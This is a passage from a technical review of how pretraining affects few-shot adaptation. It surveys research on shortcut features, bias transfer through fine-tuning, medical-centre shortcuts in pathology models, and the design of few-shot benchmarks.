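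Prominent features can also have an advantage because a network learns them faster. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies this with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. For a very wide network trained with squared loss, the kernel splits the training labels into patterns that the network learns independently. After training for time t with learning rate η, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ is e^(−ηλt) of its original size. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error has fallen to 1% when the other's is still at 63%.

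Lim and colleagues use two measures to compare a shortcut with the true label. Predictability is how well a feature agrees with the true labels. Availability is how closely it matches the patterns that the network learns fastest. For a feature that assigns the labels g to the training examples, and a kernel matrix K, it is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

A typical shortcut has lower predictability than the true label but higher availability.

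In linear networks, they show that a shortcut becomes more available when most of the training data share it, and that longer training need not remove the shortcut's advantage. Suppose 95% of the examples form one cluster and 5% another, with perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin and a variance of 1 within each cluster. After training converges, the weights along the directions of the two centres are about 0.49 and 0.05 in magnitude. If the examples in each cluster were identical, both weights would be 1. The imbalance therefore has a lasting effect only because the examples within a cluster vary, as real photographs do.

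Lim and colleagues then fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on datasets including Waterbirds, whose training photographs show 95% of waterbirds against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The shortcut was more available than the true label, and the network's predictions on the test images matched the shortcut about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. The match is weak evidence by itself, because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting those predictions. The difference in availability was also small, but it appeared with several loss functions and on a second dataset, of faces.

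Pretraining can also favour the true feature. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained to distinguish cats from dogs on a dataset in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. Without pretraining, the model relied on colour, which was more available than species both early and late in training. After ImageNet pretraining, species was more available throughout, and the predictions mostly followed it. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the many cats and dogs in ImageNet.

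The target data stayed the same, so pretraining alone changed which feature the network used. But pretraining on similar animals doesn't always stop a network from favoring a shortcut. ImageNet also has dozens of bird classes, yet the shortcut still did better on Waterbirds, perhaps because ImageNet's labels separate cats from dogs but not waterbirds from landbirds. A few-shot test would give the network even less evidence against a shortcut, because it has far fewer images than either target dataset.

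### Examples that select an existing skill

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied 18 language models with up to 27 billion weights and found evidence that adaptation mainly draws on skills a model already has. They adapted the models with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. They then split what LoRA adds into an average shared by all inputs and a remainder that varies by input. Across 17 tasks, such as answering science questions and classifying news, the average alone kept 85% of the accuracy gain.

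This led to a simpler method, the shift adapter, which trains one vector per layer and adds it to the model's internal state for every input. Mean accuracy on the 17 tasks was 62.0% before adaptation, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the shift adapter. Because the added vectors are the same for every input, the frozen model has to compute whatever makes its answer to one question differ from its answer to another. But the vectors can contain new knowledge. In another experiment, shift adapters stored about 200 entries of an arbitrary table.

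To separate stored content from existing skills, Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on only eight examples and tested them on 200 others. They used four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights and three kinds of target:

- Traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate.
- Transformations, such as repeating the last word of the input.
- A lookup table that assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet. The correct answer is the word for the input's first letter, and the eight examples covered eight of the 26 letters.

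| After training on eight examples | Shift adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Traits: share of the gain from 80 examples | 59% | 71% |
| Transformations: share of the gain from 80 examples | 68% | 66% |
| Lookup table: accuracy on the 8 letters seen | 28% | 48% |
| Lookup table: accuracy on the 18 letters not seen | 0.1% | 0% |

The last row is a control. Its scores are near zero because nobody could work out the missing entries of an arbitrary table. When pretraining offers nothing to build on, eight examples teach a model at most those eight entries, and often not even those. With traits and transformations, eight examples were enough for most of the gain on inputs the adapter had never seen.

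Gröger and colleagues found a similar result when they trained three shift adapters on separate sets of eight examples and averaged their vectors. For traits, the averaged adapter kept 59% of the full gain and a single adapter kept 47%, so different examples evidently led to a common direction. For the lookup table, where each adapter had stored different entries, averaging reduced the share of the gain kept from 10% to 7%.

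The skills appeared during pretraining. Gröger and colleagues repeated the adaptation at several stages in the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, neither adapter did better than always giving the most common answer until some time after 105 billion tokens. These adapters learned from ordinary training sets, so even plentiful target data could not replace the missing pretraining.

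One result fits this account less well. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the shift adapter could do so for only 7 or 8. Gröger and colleagues take this to mean that the model had not yet developed the capacity. But LoRA used only 160 training questions, so either fine-tuning can teach a model a lot from little data, or the model had already learned the scripts in a form that adding a constant vector could not bring out.

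The findings also don't carry over directly to in-context learning. The average change that prompt examples made to the model's internal state was nearly perpendicular to LoRA's. Applying only this average change kept 64% of the gain for traits and 46% for transformations, compared with 87% and 89% for LoRA in the same runs. The effect of prompting therefore seems to depend more on the individual input than LoRA's does.

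### New facts built on old categories

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, study a case between using an old skill, such as answering in French, and learning something new, such as an arbitrary table. The labels are new, but the model already knows the categories behind them. They start with a relation that the model learned in pretraining, such as the one between places and continents, and give each answer a random new name. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tune the model on sentences about an invented novel in which the emblem of Paris is a crab, without mentioning continents. If the model then gives Munich a crab too, it must have used something it had already learned about the two cities.

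Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations and 11 language models of 2 to 27 billion weights, fine-tuning all the weights. Each answer had at least four training subjects (here, places) and at least one held-out subject. After training, every model labeled every training subject correctly, but accuracy on the held-out subjects varied widely across relations.

This accuracy tended to be higher for relations whose original answers a linear classifier could read more easily from the pretrained model. Before any fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze recorded the model's internal state at the end of each subject's name and reduced it to the 16 directions in which the states varied most. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer, such as the continent, on some of the training subjects and tested it on the others. Within each model, the correlation between this score and the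 accuracy on held-out subjects after fine-tuning was 0.87 to 0.92 across the 70 relations.

A relation might do well on both measures because it is easy or familiar. Mehri and Schütze therefore controlled for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects appear in a large body of pretraining text, and how accurate the model was on the original facts. With all four controls, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. New random labels and different training seeds made almost no difference on the smallest model, and neither did replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories.

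The ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.63 to 0.74, and fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the linear classifier's score. So a model may correctly complete "Munich is located in" but be unable to build on that fact when it learns something new.

The models' mistakes partly followed the same pattern. When a model wrongly labeled Munich "zebra", Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether the linear classifier had also ranked Asia highly for Munich. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling the wrong answers. The pretrained model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling, so most of the errors remain unexplained.

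The models did learn something new, since no earlier text connected Munich with a crab in this novel. But the examples mainly supplied a name for a group of places, and the pretrained representation determined which other places belonged to that group. As with images, the prominence of features mattered, because the linear classifier could use only the 16 directions in which the model's states varied most.

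Fine-tuning used a small learning rate and no weight decay, which tend to leave pretrained structure in place, so it may have strengthened the dependence. The evidence is also correlational, because Mehri and Schütze measured how readable each relation was but did not change it. Some other property of well-represented relations could explain part of the effect.

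## Do fine-tuned models inherit biases and shortcuts?

Fine-tuned models often inherit biases and shortcuts from pretraining, especially when the fine-tuning data never contradict them. Some biases in image models have survived fine-tuning on 50,000 images, while others disappeared after about 500. The evidence on CLIP and language models is newer and harder to interpret, because researchers have mostly compared already trained models instead of deliberately introducing a known bias and tracking it through fine-tuning.

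### A yellow square on photographs of dogs

Salman and colleagues planted a bias so that they would know exactly what to look for. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, left the labels unchanged, and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to a range of target datasets in which no picture had the square. To measure bias transfer, they took the test images that the adapted network classified correctly, added the square, and counted how often the answer became wrong:

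attack success rate = P(wrong answer with the square | right answer without it)

The name comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone secretly plants such a trigger in the training data. A square covering part of a picture can confuse any network, so a second network, pretrained on the original ImageNet, served as a control.

With a linear probe, the network pretrained on images with the squares was consistently more sensitive to them than the control. Full fine-tuning weakened this effect but did not remove it. Salman and colleagues also tested other architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the bias transferred with a linear probe. But under full fine-tuning, those architectures were less sensitive to the squares than the ResNet-18, so the main results may overstate how much of this bias remains after full fine-tuning.

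The adapted network can't classify a flower as a dog, because the target task has no dog class. It probably still responds strongly to the square, and that response favours whichever flower class fits it. The bias transferred even when only a small share of the dog photographs were marked. Marking more of them made the pretrained network more sensitive to the square but, surprisingly, had no clear effect on the adapted one.

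Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square to target images at random, equally often in every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but a linear probe removed only part of it. A linear probe only reweights the coordinates of the representation, so it can't stop the square from altering coordinates that the task needs.

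### People, faces and fences

The yellow squares were artificial, so the next two experiments used biases that could occur naturally. In one, a network learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 485 cats and 485 dogs with no people in the pictures. The presence of a person still strongly affected its answers, with both a linear probe and full fine-tuning.

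In the other experiment, the pretraining task was to classify faces as young or old. Of the 5,000 young faces, 4,000 were women's, and of the 5,000 old faces, 4,000 were men's. The network learned to associate men with old age. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 women's faces, half of them young, did not remove the association, and neither did fine-tuning it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of young and old men and women. In both cases the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on a balanced set of faces.

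Finally, Salman and colleagues looked for biases that ImageNet already contained. One of its classes is "chain-link fence", and a network trained on ImageNet tends to predict that class when a chain-like pattern covers a picture of something else. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has no class for fences, and laid the pattern over all the test images. The fine-tuned network's predictions became heavily skewed towards particular classes, while a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread its predictions almost evenly.

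| Bias in pretraining | Target images | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Bias remained | Bias remained, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares spread evenly over the classes | Bias partly remained | Bias disappeared |
| Dogs pictured with people | Cats and dogs without people | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Old men, young women | Women only, half of them young | Bias remained | Bias remained |
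| Old men, young women | Equal numbers of each gender and age | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Chain-link pattern | CIFAR-10 | Bias remained | Bias remained |

The fence result has a weaker control than the others, a network trained from scratch. That network lacks everything ImageNet pretraining provides, not just the fence class, so the comparison can't show that the fence photographs caused the bias. Pretraining on ImageNet without that class would be a better test. The general finding is still convincing because the experiments with squares, people and faces compared two pretrained networks, and similar skews appeared with a yellow disc (resembling ImageNet's tennis balls) and a hat.

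None of these experiments was designed to study few-shot learning. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, far more than any few-shot test, and even that many did not remove the fence bias. The fence pattern also skewed predictions on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower with 20 training images per class, the upper end of the few-shot range.

### How many images does it take to remove a bias?

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, which gave it a strong representation of gender. They pretrained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes, and measured the difference in false positive rate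 between women and men. If a classifier wrongly detects earrings on 30% of the women without them and 10% of the men without them, the difference is 20 percentage points.

The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the most biased control for four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Wang and Russakovsky found that bias was more likely to transfer if the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data or less conspicuous than gender.

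One experiment compared how conspicuous two features are by training a network on faces in which both always appeared together, so that it could use either. The network was then tested on faces with every combination of the two, and the feature it predicted better was considered more conspicuous. For example, eyeglasses were easier to learn than gender, and a slightly open mouth was harder to learn than gender.

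Wang and Russakovsky also varied the number of fine-tuning images from 16 to about 130,000, so the low end covers few-shot adaptation. With few images, the network pretrained on gender was usually more biased than the control. The difference disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A network trained from scratch was less biased than either, but also less accurate until it had the full dataset.

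They also tried to reduce the bias by changing the fine-tuning images. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, had an AUC of 0.88 after fine-tuning on 1,024 such images. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a negative one.) But its false positive rate was 46 points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share of the fine-tuning data to 30% reduced the difference to 27 points with no loss of AUC, even though the test data stayed the same. At 40%, the difference was 5 points, but the AUC fell to 0.85. Giving existing images different weights instead of collecting new ones had a similar but smaller effect.

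These tests show that fine-tuning data can compensate for a bias, but not how much of the bias came from pretraining. The fine-tuning data were skewed too, since most of the people with bags under their eyes were men. Reducing the bias also took larger changes to the data when there were only 128 images.

A pretrained model can also do badly on things that were rare in its training data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks to recognize 15 household objects using 128 photographs, about nine per object. Around 13 of the photographs came from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection, and the rest from COCO, whose pictures come largely from richer regions. On test photographs from Dollar Street, a network pretrained on ImageNet had the correct object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse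 dataset. Doubling the number of Dollar Street photographs to about 26 of the 128 raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

About 13 well-chosen photographs therefore made more difference than switching to the more suitable pretraining dataset. But all three scores are very low for a test that allows five guesses, so the comparison may not hold for networks that have learned the task properly.

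### Why the two sets of results differ

Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze most of the network. This fits the experiment in which squares appeared equally often in every class, since only full fine-tuning removed the bias there. It doesn't explain why the people and the fences still affected the network after full fine-tuning.

A better explanation is that the target data in those experiments contained nothing that could correct the bias. Adding more CIFAR-10 images would not correct the network's response to fences, just as the linear model's weight on the watermark stays the same if no training example contains a watermark. In the experiments of Wang and Russakovsky, the fine-tuning images showed both men and women, so a network that relied on gender made errors that training could correct.

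Wang and Russakovsky split COCO by how strongly the objects in each image were correlated with gender, then fine-tuned pretrained networks on the more correlated half. Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 made the difference between the networks larger. They suggest that these data were so skewed that the shortcut was still worth learning. More images help only if enough of them contradict the shortcut, and a few-shot support set may contain no such images. If 5% of the images in a target dataset contradict it, ten labelled examples drawn at random have a 60% chance of including none of them.

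The experiment on age and gender by Salman and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Wang and Russakovsky's results. The network was still biased after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces, although Wang and Russakovsky needed at most about 4,096 images to remove the effect of pretraining for the two attributes they followed. Age may be less conspicuous than gender, which would make the shortcut harder to remove. The pretraining task probably mattered too. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to judge age, partly by gender, and its existing features may have fitted the new labels well enough to leave few errors to correct. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned only gender and had to learn to detect earrings or bags under the eyes during fine-tuning. The two groups also used different architectures and training settings, and neither tested these explanations separately.

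### Biases that pretraining does not repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found that pretraining usually doesn't make a model resist biases in the fine-tuning data, even though the model has seen a much wider range of examples. Pretraining helped with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, such as night photographs for a model fine-tuned on daytime ones. It did not help much when the fine-tuning data covered the relevant cases but in misleading proportions, for example if 90% of the cats were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors.

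They explain this with the linear argument described earlier, in which the pretrained weights matter only in directions that the fine-tuning data don't cover. Useful knowledge about night-time photographs can therefore survive fine-tuning for the same reason that a fence bias can.

To test this on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on ordinary test images. Otherwise, a pretrained model could look more robust simply because it is more accurate on everything. The pretrained model's extra accuracy on altered images is called its effective robustness. For example, if models trained from scratch that get 75% on ordinary images typically get 60% on altered ones, a pretrained model that gets 75% and 68% has an effective robustness of 8 points.

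One study altered ImageNet in four ways and fully fine-tuned two pretrained transformers on each version. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness when the test images had a tint or orientation that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. Their effective robustness was close to zero when a tint predicted the class during fine-tuning but not in the test, and when only the class frequencies changed.

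The rule has exceptions. For example, Lim and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining overcame a colour shortcut in pictures of cats and dogs. Effective robustness excludes improvements that come with higher overall accuracy, which could explain part of the difference between the two results.

In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model trained to classify hair colour can learn to use gender as a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a small dataset without this shortcut by editing photographs of women to change only the hair colour, and keeping both versions. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, which is the most useful result for anyone with little labelled data. The model also worked on blond men, the group that the shortcut is most likely to misclassify, even though its fine-tuning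 images showed only women.

Sixty-four images of two classes is slightly above the usual few-shot range. But the experiment suggests that a few balanced examples can be more useful than a large biased dataset if the model has already learned the rest in pretraining. A network trained from scratch on edited images also avoided the shortcut, but it needed many more of them to become accurate.

### Social biases in CLIP

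In the image experiments described so far, researchers planted or amplified a bias, or compared pretraining with no pretraining. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, instead tested whether, among 29 existing CLIP models, those with more social bias produced more biased systems after further training. To measure each model's bias, they checked, for example, whether it retrieved the right caption equally often for pictures of different groups, and whether it favoured some groups when searching for faces that matched a description. They then used each model as the image encoder of systems that answer questions about pictures or write captions, and measured the bias of these systems.

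Tests across 28 combinations of bias measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone showed no consistent relationship between the bias of a CLIP model and that of the system built on it. A proposed explanation is that training the different encoders to work with the same kind of frozen language model makes their representations more alike, whatever their original biases.

This is fairly weak evidence against bias transfer. The 29 models differ in architecture, dataset size and length of training, but nobody gave them biases of known strength, and with so few models a moderate correlation is easy to miss. The measurements were also unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole set of images had the highest bias on the images with guitars. If a pretrained model's measured bias depends so much on the images used, a single score may not predict its bias on another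 task, even if bias does transfer. Ramos and colleagues trained their systems in the ordinary way, not from a few examples.

### Stereotypes in language models

*Bias after Prompting* by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) reports that most earlier work on language models also found little transfer of bias. These studies mainly fine-tuned older models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, and compared biases before and after. Many measured bias differently in the pretrained and fine-tuned models, so a low correlation might be due more to the different measures than to a lack of transfer.

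Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure throughout and studied prompting instead of fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The plumber phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They first had the model continue a text, and then gave it a multiple-choice question, either alone or after three solved examples.

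Prompting hardly changed the pattern of bias across the 40 occupations. The correlation between each model's biases before and after prompting was at least 0.94, and it remained at least 0.90 when Sivakumar and colleagues used 20 to 100 examples and varied how stereotypical they were. The few-shot examples therefore did not change which occupations a model treated as male or female.

Prompting could change the strength of the bias, however. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average absolute bias fell from 22.0% to 11.2% with three examples in the prompt. Halving every occupation's bias would leave the correlation at 1, so a correlation of 0.94 doesn't mean that prompting had no effect.

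The correlation also can't show that the bias came from a particular pretraining dataset. The smaller Llama model's biases matched the shares of men and women in American occupations, and many models probably learn similar stereotypes from different texts. One model's bias before prompting might therefore correlate well with another model's bias afterwards. Sivakumar and colleagues provide some evidence that the stereotypes predate instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. For Mistral and Falcon, the biases of the base and instruction-tuned models correlated above 0.98. But they make no causal claim, and establishing one would require changing the pretraining text, as Shin and colleagues did when they compared Korean models.

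### Which hospital did the slide come from?

In pathology, the study of diseased tissue, a feature that a model learns in pretraining can later become a shortcut. Developers pretrain pathology models on large collections of microscope images so that hospitals can adapt them to a diagnosis with few labels. But laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves traces in the images. If most of the cancer slides in a target dataset come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

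De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small image patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

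Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, and a simple classifier using its representation identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

The errors followed the same pattern. Of the patches of the wrong cancer type that were nearest to a given patch in Phikon-v2's representation, more than 95% came from the same centre as that patch. If the centre had no influence, about 20% would have.

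A larger benchmark, PathoROB, gave similar results. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues found robustness problems in all 20 models they tested, using tissue from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, reports that the hospital a sample came from could be predicted from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

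A control in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* by Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) suggests that pretraining on pathology images is only part of the cause of this problem. They tested 20 pathology models on patches of lymph node and recovered the centre each patch came from with 91–100% accuracy, after adjusting for unequal numbers of patches. The control, DINOv2-base, was pretrained on ordinary photographs and reached 91%. The traces are evidently easy to detect in the images, even with a representation not trained on tissue.

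Pretraining did affect how prominent the traces were compared with signs of disease. For each patch, Grisi and colleagues measured its average distance to the five most similar patches with the same diagnosis from another centre (d_same), and to the five most similar with a different diagnosis from its own centre (d_other). They combined the two into a margin:

margin = (d_other − d_same) / (d_other + d_same)

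A positive margin means the diagnosis matters more than the centre. The median ranged from 0.20 for the best pathology models to −0.44 for the worst, Hibou-L. At −0.44, patches with the wrong diagnosis from the same centre are only about 40% as far away as patches with the right diagnosis from elsewhere. DINOv2-base had a median of 0.05, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all of them at detecting tumours. The models differ in architecture and training method as well as data, so their pretraining images may not explain the whole range.

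The margin also predicted how easily a classifier would adopt the shortcut. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which the centre and the diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets when the test patches came from the same centres as the training patches. It was 0.64 to 0.85 at other centres because the unfamiliar images caused additional errors.

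These experiments did not use few-shot adaptation, but having only a handful of examples would probably make the problem worse. Suppose a support set has k tumour patches and k healthy ones, each equally likely to come from either of two hospitals. The probability that all the tumour patches come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other is 2 × (1/2)²ᵏ, which is 50% with one patch per class, 12.5% with two and 0.2% with five. Hospital would therefore perfectly predict diagnosis in half of all 1-shot support sets, giving the classifier a shortcut even if the two were unrelated in the population.

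Choosing the examples deliberately can help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour and found that even the best lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few such slides to the classifier's training data substantially reduced the loss. The effect resembles that of the extra Dollar Street photographs, although this was not a few-shot test because the classifier already had its original training set.

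Pretrained models can also be improved before anyone adapts them. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the PathoROB results showed a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of pretraining data and robustness. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained existing models further to reduce the influence of staining and scanning. Every model improved on PathoROB's version of the robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, with gains of 0.05 to 0.37. How well the representations separated the biological classes changed only slightly. The improved models tended towards a score of about 0.9, so those that started lowest had the most to gain.

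## Do standard few-shot benchmarks measure learning from few examples?

Standard few-shot benchmarks only partly measure learning from few examples. They test a model on classes absent from its pretraining dataset, but usually take those classes from the same collection of images as the pretraining classes. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model can learn a new class in a familiar domain, but weak evidence that it can do so in other domains. When a model is pretrained on ImageNet or web images, the pretraining data often includes the test classes, and researchers disagree about whether that matters.

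### Separate classes, same domain

The usual protocol splits a single dataset by class. Researchers normally pretrain on 64 of miniImageNet's 100 classes, choose settings on another 16 and test on the remaining 20. They use the same split for CIFAR-FS, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs, and divide Omniglot's handwritten characters in a similar way.

Many methods also pretrain in episodes. In each episode, they draw a few of the pretraining classes, divide their pictures into a support set and a query set, and adjust the weights to reduce errors on the query set. After thousands of episodes, the network has been trained on the same kind of task as in the test, with the same kind of pictures.

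Splitting by class ensures that the network gets no labelled picture of a test class before the test, but the test pictures can still resemble those used in pretraining. miniImageNet contains pairs of similar classes, such as house finches and robins, meerkats and ferrets, and catamarans and yawls, and a split can easily put one of a pair in pretraining and the other in the test. The pretraining and test pictures also share colours, textures and typical backgrounds. In Omniglot, every character is a black-and-white drawing of a few pen strokes.

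Galan-Cuenca and colleagues object that this setup is unrealistic as well as easy. A hospital with only five labelled scans of a rare disease is unlikely to have thousands of labelled scans of other diseases from the same kind of machine.

### How much does a familiar domain help?

To measure the advantage, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used eight datasets: miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, Omniglot, three other sets of historical or handwritten characters (Greek, Egyptian and East Asian), musical notation, and medical scans of organs. Each served in turn as the target. They compared three starting points:

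- With no pretraining, the network learned only from the support set.
- With in-domain pretraining, it first trained on other classes of the target dataset.
- With out-of-domain pretraining, it first trained on one of the other datasets.

They repeated this with three older few-shot designs. Matching Networks use the weighted vote of Vinyals and colleagues. Prototypical Networks average the vectors of each class's support images and assign each query to the class with the nearest average. Relation Networks train a small additional network to judge how similar two images are. The tests had 5 or 20 classes with 1, 5 or 10 examples of each. Every result is an average over 4,000 episodes and five repetitions.

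The table gives the gain in accuracy over no pretraining, in percentage points. The out-of-domain figures are averages over all the outside datasets.

| Target | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight datasets | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| miniImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |

Pretraining on data from other domains provided most of the benefit, but in-domain pretraining added nearly 10 points more, which Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call an optimistic bias in the standard protocol. On the four character datasets and the musical notation dataset, in-domain pretraining raised accuracy by about 37 to 46 points, well above the average gain from outside sources.

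Galan-Cuenca and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained networks on the support set of each episode. This raised accuracy by 7.69 points on average after out-of-domain pretraining, but by only 1.37 after in-domain pretraining. As the number of examples per class increased from one to ten, the change in accuracy rose from 3.80 to 10.15 points after out-of-domain pretraining and from −0.45 to 3.19 after in-domain pretraining.

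The support set thus contributed least under the standard protocol, even though that protocol is supposed to measure learning from the support set. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, because the in-domain networks started from a higher accuracy and had less room to improve. The low gains with one example per class are also unsurprising, because the fine-tuning method makes small practice tasks out of the support images, and with only one image per class, the same image has to be both the example and the query.

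Pretraining on the outside data helped almost as much without labels. In one variant, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treated each unlabelled image as its own class. Altered copies of the image formed the support set, and the network had to match the original to them. After fine-tuning on the support set, the average gain was 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 for pretraining with real labels. If a network can learn this much from unlabelled images, withholding the labels of the test classes does little to ensure that a benchmark measures learning from few examples.

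### Why separate classes are not enough

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues explain the gap with a relation adapted from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that learn from one kind of data and work on another:

R_target ≲ R_source + ½ disc(source, target) + λ

R_target is the expected error on the queries of a new target episode. The relation limits it, approximately, by the sum of three terms:

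- R_source is the same error on episodes from the pretraining dataset. It will be low if the network has learned its pretraining task well, whether or not that task resembles the target.
- disc(source, target) is the discrepancy between the two datasets after the network has turned their images into vectors. Roughly speaking, it is large if a simple classifier could tell from a vector which dataset the image came from.
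- λ is the error that would remain for the best single predictor on both datasets, given this representation. It is large if, for example, the target classes differ in details that the network has learned to ignore. Fine-tuning on the support set can reduce this term.

None of the terms measures whether the two datasets share classes. If a network is pretrained on half of Omniglot's characters and tested on the other half, the datasets share no classes, but the discrepancy is close to zero because all the images look alike. The discrepancy would be much larger if the network were pretrained on photographs and tested on musical notation.

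In this setting, the relation is a guide rather than a proved bound. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues acknowledge that the classical results do not directly cover few-shot tests in which the two datasets have different classes and every episode needs a new classifier. They also did not calculate the three terms for their networks. Even a proved upper limit would not determine a particular network's error, which could be far below the limit despite a large discrepancy.

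### The choice of outside data

The 9.66-point gap compares in-domain pretraining with the average outside source, which includes unlikely choices such as organ scans for recognising handwriting. In the 20-way 5-shot tests on Omniglot, the best outside source beat in-domain pretraining (72.6% against 61.7%), though the average one gave 53.8%. The best source was probably another set of characters. The East Asian set has about ten times as many images as Omniglot, and Galan-Cuenca and colleagues count it as out-of-domain because it is a different dataset, although both consist of handwritten characters.

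With five classes and one example per class, Omniglot fits the argument better. In-domain pretraining gave 62.3%, while pretraining on outside sources averaged 43.4%, and the worst outside source was about 27 points below in-domain pretraining.

The best outside source beat the worst by an average of 11.2 points, more than the gap between in-domain pretraining and the average outside source. So "out-of-domain" covers very different cases. Similarly, the seven web collections of Entezari et al. suited different targets.

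The overall comparison between in-domain pretraining and the best outside source is less clear. With fine-tuning on the support set, the best source for each target gave an average gain of 33.40 points, almost the same as the 33.41 from in-domain pretraining without fine-tuning. But the appendix lists a gain of 45.02 points for the best sources without fine-tuning. That would be far better than in-domain pretraining, and would mean fine-tuning made the best sources worse, even though it helped on average for every target. The averages may cover different sets of tests, in which case they are not comparable.

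Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also looked for a way to pick a good source dataset before pretraining on it. They measured how similar each pair of datasets was in brightness, sharpness, number of classes, the overlap of their representations and other respects. Individual measures correlated only weakly with the gain in accuracy, at most about 0.37. Factor analysis, which combines correlated measures into a few underlying scores, produced one score that had a correlation of 0.75 with the gain. The source with the highest score was typically close to the best available, with a median shortfall of 1.37 points.

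This result is probably somewhat optimistic. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues chose the score because it correlated with the accuracy gains in their own experiments, and they don't describe testing it on a target they hadn't used to choose it. The much simpler rule of preferring a source of the same general kind as the target, such as handwriting for handwriting, also did well. Its median shortfall was 2.41 points, though its results varied more between targets.

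### Small gaps on photographs

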